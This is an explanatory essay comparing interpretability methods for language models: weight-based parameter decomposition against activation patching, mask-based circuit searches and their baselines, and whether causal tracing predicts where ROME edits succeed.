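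Braun and colleagues make a stronger case against circuit-finding methods, which typically describe each connection with a single interaction strength. A parameter component contains the weights that produce the interaction, so it could in principle explain what the connection computes as well as how much it matters.

VPD has only partly achieved this so far. To trace a prediction through their four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input. These graphs leave out the functional relationship between the subcomponents, so they can't be used to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues call these explanations incomplete and plan to study how subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities.

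Patching can also isolate connections, including some in a transformer that no single weight matrix contains. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each write $(1,0)$ to the residual stream, and two later MLP layers read it. Removing A's output weights eliminates its contribution to both MLP layers. Removing the second MLP layer's read direction $(1,0)$ eliminates both heads' contributions to that layer. Path patching can change what the second layer receives from A and leave the other three connections intact. Removing a subcomponent could do the same only if no other part of the network wrote along that subcomponent's read vector.

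### One edit for every input

A weight edit applies to every input and at every position in a text, so its side effects are easy to measure. After removing a subcomponent that seems to serve one topic, researchers can run the edited model on thousands of unrelated texts and check whether its outputs have changed.

Causal importance is a different kind of claim. VPD's importances and masks vary from one token position to the next, so the masked model in effect uses different matrices at each position. By the algebra above, it subtracts

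$$(1-m_t)\,(V^\top x_t)\,U$$

from the output at position $t$, which is an intervention on activations.

A permanent edit based on the importances needs its own test. Suppose a subcomponent is important on 1% of tokens. Its masks can show that removing it on the other 99% is harmless, but a permanent edit removes it on every token. This changes the model's computation on the 1%, and attention can carry that change to later tokens where the subcomponent had seemed irrelevant.

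Unlike the masks, the read and write vectors stay the same for every input, and their outer products must add up to the original matrix. Training therefore cannot introduce a new vector for each input, as a researcher who patches activations can. These constraints restrict the explanation, even though the intervention itself could take place in activation space.

### Parts that cross heads and layers

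The query matrix of an attention layer contains the weights of all its heads, so one write vector can have entries in several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their attention subcomponents typically span multiple heads. Patching one whole head at a time would split such a subcomponent and mix each piece with the head's other computations.

That is an argument against using heads as units, whether in weights or activations. In this model, each of the six heads produces a 128-dimensional query, and together the queries form a vector of 768 numbers. A researcher can patch any direction in that space, including one that spans all six heads. Learned activation directions can also span layers. Braun and colleagues cite crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers at once and can find representations spread across them.

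They object that activations are the results of a network's mechanisms, so a representation that spans layers isn't yet a mechanism that spans layers. This is fair, but each VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and VPD's method of grouping subcomponents across matrices is still rough. The clearest examples of parameter components that span layers come from the toy models in APD and SPD.

### Does removing weights avoid the choice of a baseline?

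Anyone who patches an activation must choose what to replace it with. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another prompt, citing an argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that could occur. Bushnaq and colleagues write that working on parameters "avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space".

Removing a subcomponent from the weights fixes the baseline at zero, so the researcher does not choose it. Replacing $V^\top x$ with a baseline $b$ changes the output by $(b - V^\top x)U$, and removing the subcomponent is the case $b = 0$. If $V^\top x$ lies between 9 and 11 on all ordinary text, zero is a value that later layers have never received.

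Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes the bracket in "< u , v", where the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When they removed all but one of the relevant attention output subcomponents in the last layer, the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one, which acts like a bias, essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this happened because that subcomponent sets the typical size of the activations, not because it does anything sophisticated. A large effect from removing a subcomponent can therefore mislead researchers about what it does, and so can a large effect from zeroing activations.

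VPD partly addresses this problem because it also tests partial removal. If a subcomponent has zero importance, the output should stay the same for every baseline between zero and the subcomponent's natural value. But this range may exclude values that occur on other inputs. For example, suppose a subcomponent detects the word "not" and reverses the model's answer. In a sentence without "not", $V^\top x$ is zero and scaling it does nothing, so the subcomponent is unimportant there. Patching in its value from a sentence with "not" would reverse the answer, which would show that the answer depends on the word's absence. Weight ablation can't show this on that sentence.

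Patching activations between prompts misses any part of the network that does the same thing in both runs. Removing that part's weights or setting its activation to zero could reveal it.

### The same mask with two baselines

Conmy and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters. They converted subnetwork probing, the mask search that Cao, Sanh and Rush had used to find linguistic properties in BERT, into a search over activations. They dropped the classifier and trained the mask to match the original model's output, which removes one way for the search to learn a new task. Each gate $z$ then mixed a component's activation on the original input $x$ with its activation on a corrupted input $x'$:

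$$z\,a(x) + (1-z)\,a(x').$$

Using zero in place of $a(x')$ scales the component's output towards zero, much as a mask on its weights would.

Conmy and colleagues compared this mask with Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), a search based on activation patching. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the divergence from the original model rises by less than a chosen threshold. The researchers scored each method on how well it picked out the connections in circuits that were already known. A perfect score is 1. They joined results from different settings pessimistically, which can push a poor score below 0.5.

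| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | Mask, corrupted | Mask, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a variable in Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Compiled program: proportions | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Compiled program: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

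The first three rows come from trained language models, where corrupted activations always did better than zeros. The two methods scored within 0.05 of each other when both used corrupted activations, and switching to zeros lowered the mask's score by 0.34 to 0.64. The last two rows come from transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from written instructions, where zeros did much better. For these two tasks, the searches minimised the error in the output because the outputs aren't probabilities.

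One reason for caution is that researchers found the language-model circuits by patching activations, and Conmy and colleagues warn that those circuits probably contain errors. The correct circuit is known for certain only in the compiled programs. Still, the best baseline depended on the network, which makes it hard to argue that scaling towards zero is a neutral test.

Conmy and colleagues also searched networks whose weights they had scrambled. The masks could partly recover the target behaviour even in these networks, especially with zero activations, which suggests that masking is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Masks on the weights of random networks had shown the same weakness.

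### Masks on connections and masks on weights

Later methods put the masks on connections. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every connection between two components its own hard concrete gate. In an ordinary transformer, components add their outputs to a shared stream, so a later component can't receive a different mixture from each source. Edge Pruning therefore keeps every earlier output $y_j$ separate and gives component $i$ the input

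$$\sum_{j<i} \bigl(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\bigr),$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on a corrupted prompt. The weights stay frozen. Gates on single connections alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set that can switch off everything a component sends.

"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. On indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, all three methods removed about 96.6% of the connections in GPT-2 small. With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes to find a circuit with a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model. ACDC took over five hours and its circuit had a divergence of 0.92, while edge attribution patching took 21 seconds and its circuit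 had a divergence of 3.47. Edge Pruning also recovered both compiled programs perfectly when it used zeros as the baseline.

Bhaskar and colleagues then used 32 GPUs to search CodeLlama-13B, a language model, for connections sufficient to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". With written instructions in the prompt, 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million connections were enough for 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, 1,464 connections gave 87.25%, against 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 connections. The model has over 400 times as many weights as the 28 million that VPD decomposed, far more than any full parameter decomposition has covered, but each search covers only one task, and each connection joins whole heads or MLP layers. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can reproduce the full model's outputs perfectly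 and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

DiscoGP searches for weights and connections together. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports that joint masks matched the original model better than masks on connections alone. In three comparisons, both kinds of mask kept between 2% and 3.2% of the connections. The joint masks also removed about 97% or 98% of the weights, yet their KL divergence from the original model was 25% to 43% lower than that of the connection-only masks.

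Removing more of a network can make it more faithful because a weight mask gives the optimiser millions of extra switches, which it can use to correct errors caused by cutting connections. We would therefore expect a better fit whether or not the surviving weights did the same work in the original model. DiscoGP partly guards against this. As *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains, its objective rewards circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model bad at the task. But because the search trains for that result, achieving it is not independent evidence.

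*All Circuits Lead to Rome* says that methods that optimise a mask are generally better than methods that score connections one by one, and names DiscoGP as the best reported method. But rankings depend on what one counts. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) counted complete neurons and found that DiscoGP's weight masks removed effectively none, while its own method removed most. A mask can remove most weights without removing any neurons. Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 incoming and outgoing weights, so a mask that keeps 3% of them, spread evenly, leaves about 46 per neuron. The same paper warns that its comparison with DiscoGP is imperfect because DiscoGP replaces missing parts with zeros.

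These comparisons don't establish whether weights are better than activations, because the methods also differ in their units, baselines and training objectives. Any of these differences could account for the results.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often test a claim about where a computation is located by editing the weights there, and they treat a change in behaviour as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that this reasoning can fail badly.

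They studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts it already knew. To locate each fact by causal tracing, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers. The more the right answer recovered, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry.

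They then used ROME to make the model give a false answer. ROME edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer, and its designers had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. If tracing shows where to edit, the edit should work best in layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

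ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing may have added little because most facts in most layers had nearly the same score. But the result also held for other measures of success, another dataset and a second model. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained much less of the variation in these experiments, 58.5% on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

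Tracing helped most when fine-tuning taught the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same setup as tracing itself. Even then, the choice of which layer to edit mattered far more than whether tracing had found the fact there.

Their proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so, and an edit elsewhere can override the stored information before or after the model uses it. In their view, causal tracing still shows where a model carries information during a run, but that is a different question from where an edit would best change the model's output. If so, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact is stored where the edit was made.

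Christensen and Smith's basketball edit in GPT-2 small is some evidence for the same conclusion, since it worked best in an MLP layer that the model did not need for predicting "basketball".

### Have weight components done better?

Braun and colleagues suggest that parameter decomposition may make precise editing easier, because its components are made of the weights that an editor would change. ROME also edits weights, and its edits are rank-one matrices, as subcomponents are. But Hase and colleagues found that these edits can succeed in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact. A successful rank-one edit is therefore weak evidence that the weights it changed had been responsible for the model's original behavior.

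Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write vector of a subcomponent that is active on emoticons, which made their model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit shows that the read vector responds to emoticons, but it doesn't show what the old write vector did, because the new one would produce surprised faces either way. A low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples also gave a better trade-off than this edit between making the change and leaving other text alone.

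Removing or swapping existing parts is more informative. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap between the numpy and pandas prompts could only have worked if the old write vectors carried the right information. The targeted removals by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai are also encouraging, but neither study tested hundreds of facts at every layer to check whether importance predicts where an edit works best.

The experiments with APD, SPD and VPD don't include that test either. A fair test would edit both important and unimportant subcomponents in the same layer, allow changes of the same size to each, and compare the results over many facts. It would need to test inserting and deleting a fact separately, since the best place for one may be a poor place for the other.

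We also have a theoretical reason to expect causal importance to fail part of this test. Suppose a network stores the same answer in two places, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and outputs the larger of the two. VPD can mark $a$ as important and $b$ as unimportant, because removing any part of $b$ leaves the output at 1 as long as $a$ is in place. But raising either number to 2 changes the output to 2, even if that number is the one marked unimportant. Removing $a$ alone also doesn't delete the answer, because the output would still be $b$, which is 1.

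### What each test can support

The same small network shows why tests on weights can lead to different conclusions without any of them being wrong.

| Test | Result | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only $a$ | Output stays at 1 | $a$ is sufficient |
| Remove only $a$ | Output stays at 1 | $a$ is not necessary while $b$ is present |
| Keep $a$ and scale $b$ by any amount from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 1 | The output is robust to removing $b$ |
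| Raise $b$ to 2 | Output becomes 2 | Editing $b$ can control the output |

Showing that a part is sufficient gives the weakest support for a claim about what the original network does, especially when a search picked that part from millions of weights. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick's masks passed the sufficiency test about as well on random networks as on trained ones. Showing that a part is necessary is stronger evidence that the network relies on it, but the result depends on which other parts are present and on the baseline. The bias-like subcomponent in the bracket example was necessary but did nothing specific to brackets.

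A robustness test rules out more alternatives, but it supports a claim only about the inputs and removals searched. VPD failed after a long adversarial search, so we can conclude only a limited amount from its importances, though they are still useful for choosing which parts to study.

Correctly predicting the effect of an edit is the most useful evidence for someone who wants to change a model. To support a claim about mechanism, the prediction should also distinguish the chosen part of the model from others, for example by specifying that the same edit will fail elsewhere, and Hase and colleagues' results show why this comparison matters.

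Researchers could also run all four tests on activations. For example, they could search for the most damaging way to scale down a set of neurons or learned directions that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Activation patching usually tries only one replacement value per part, whereas parameter decomposition has included this broader search in training. Its pieces add up to the network's own weights, so every combination it tests is a set of weights for the original architecture.
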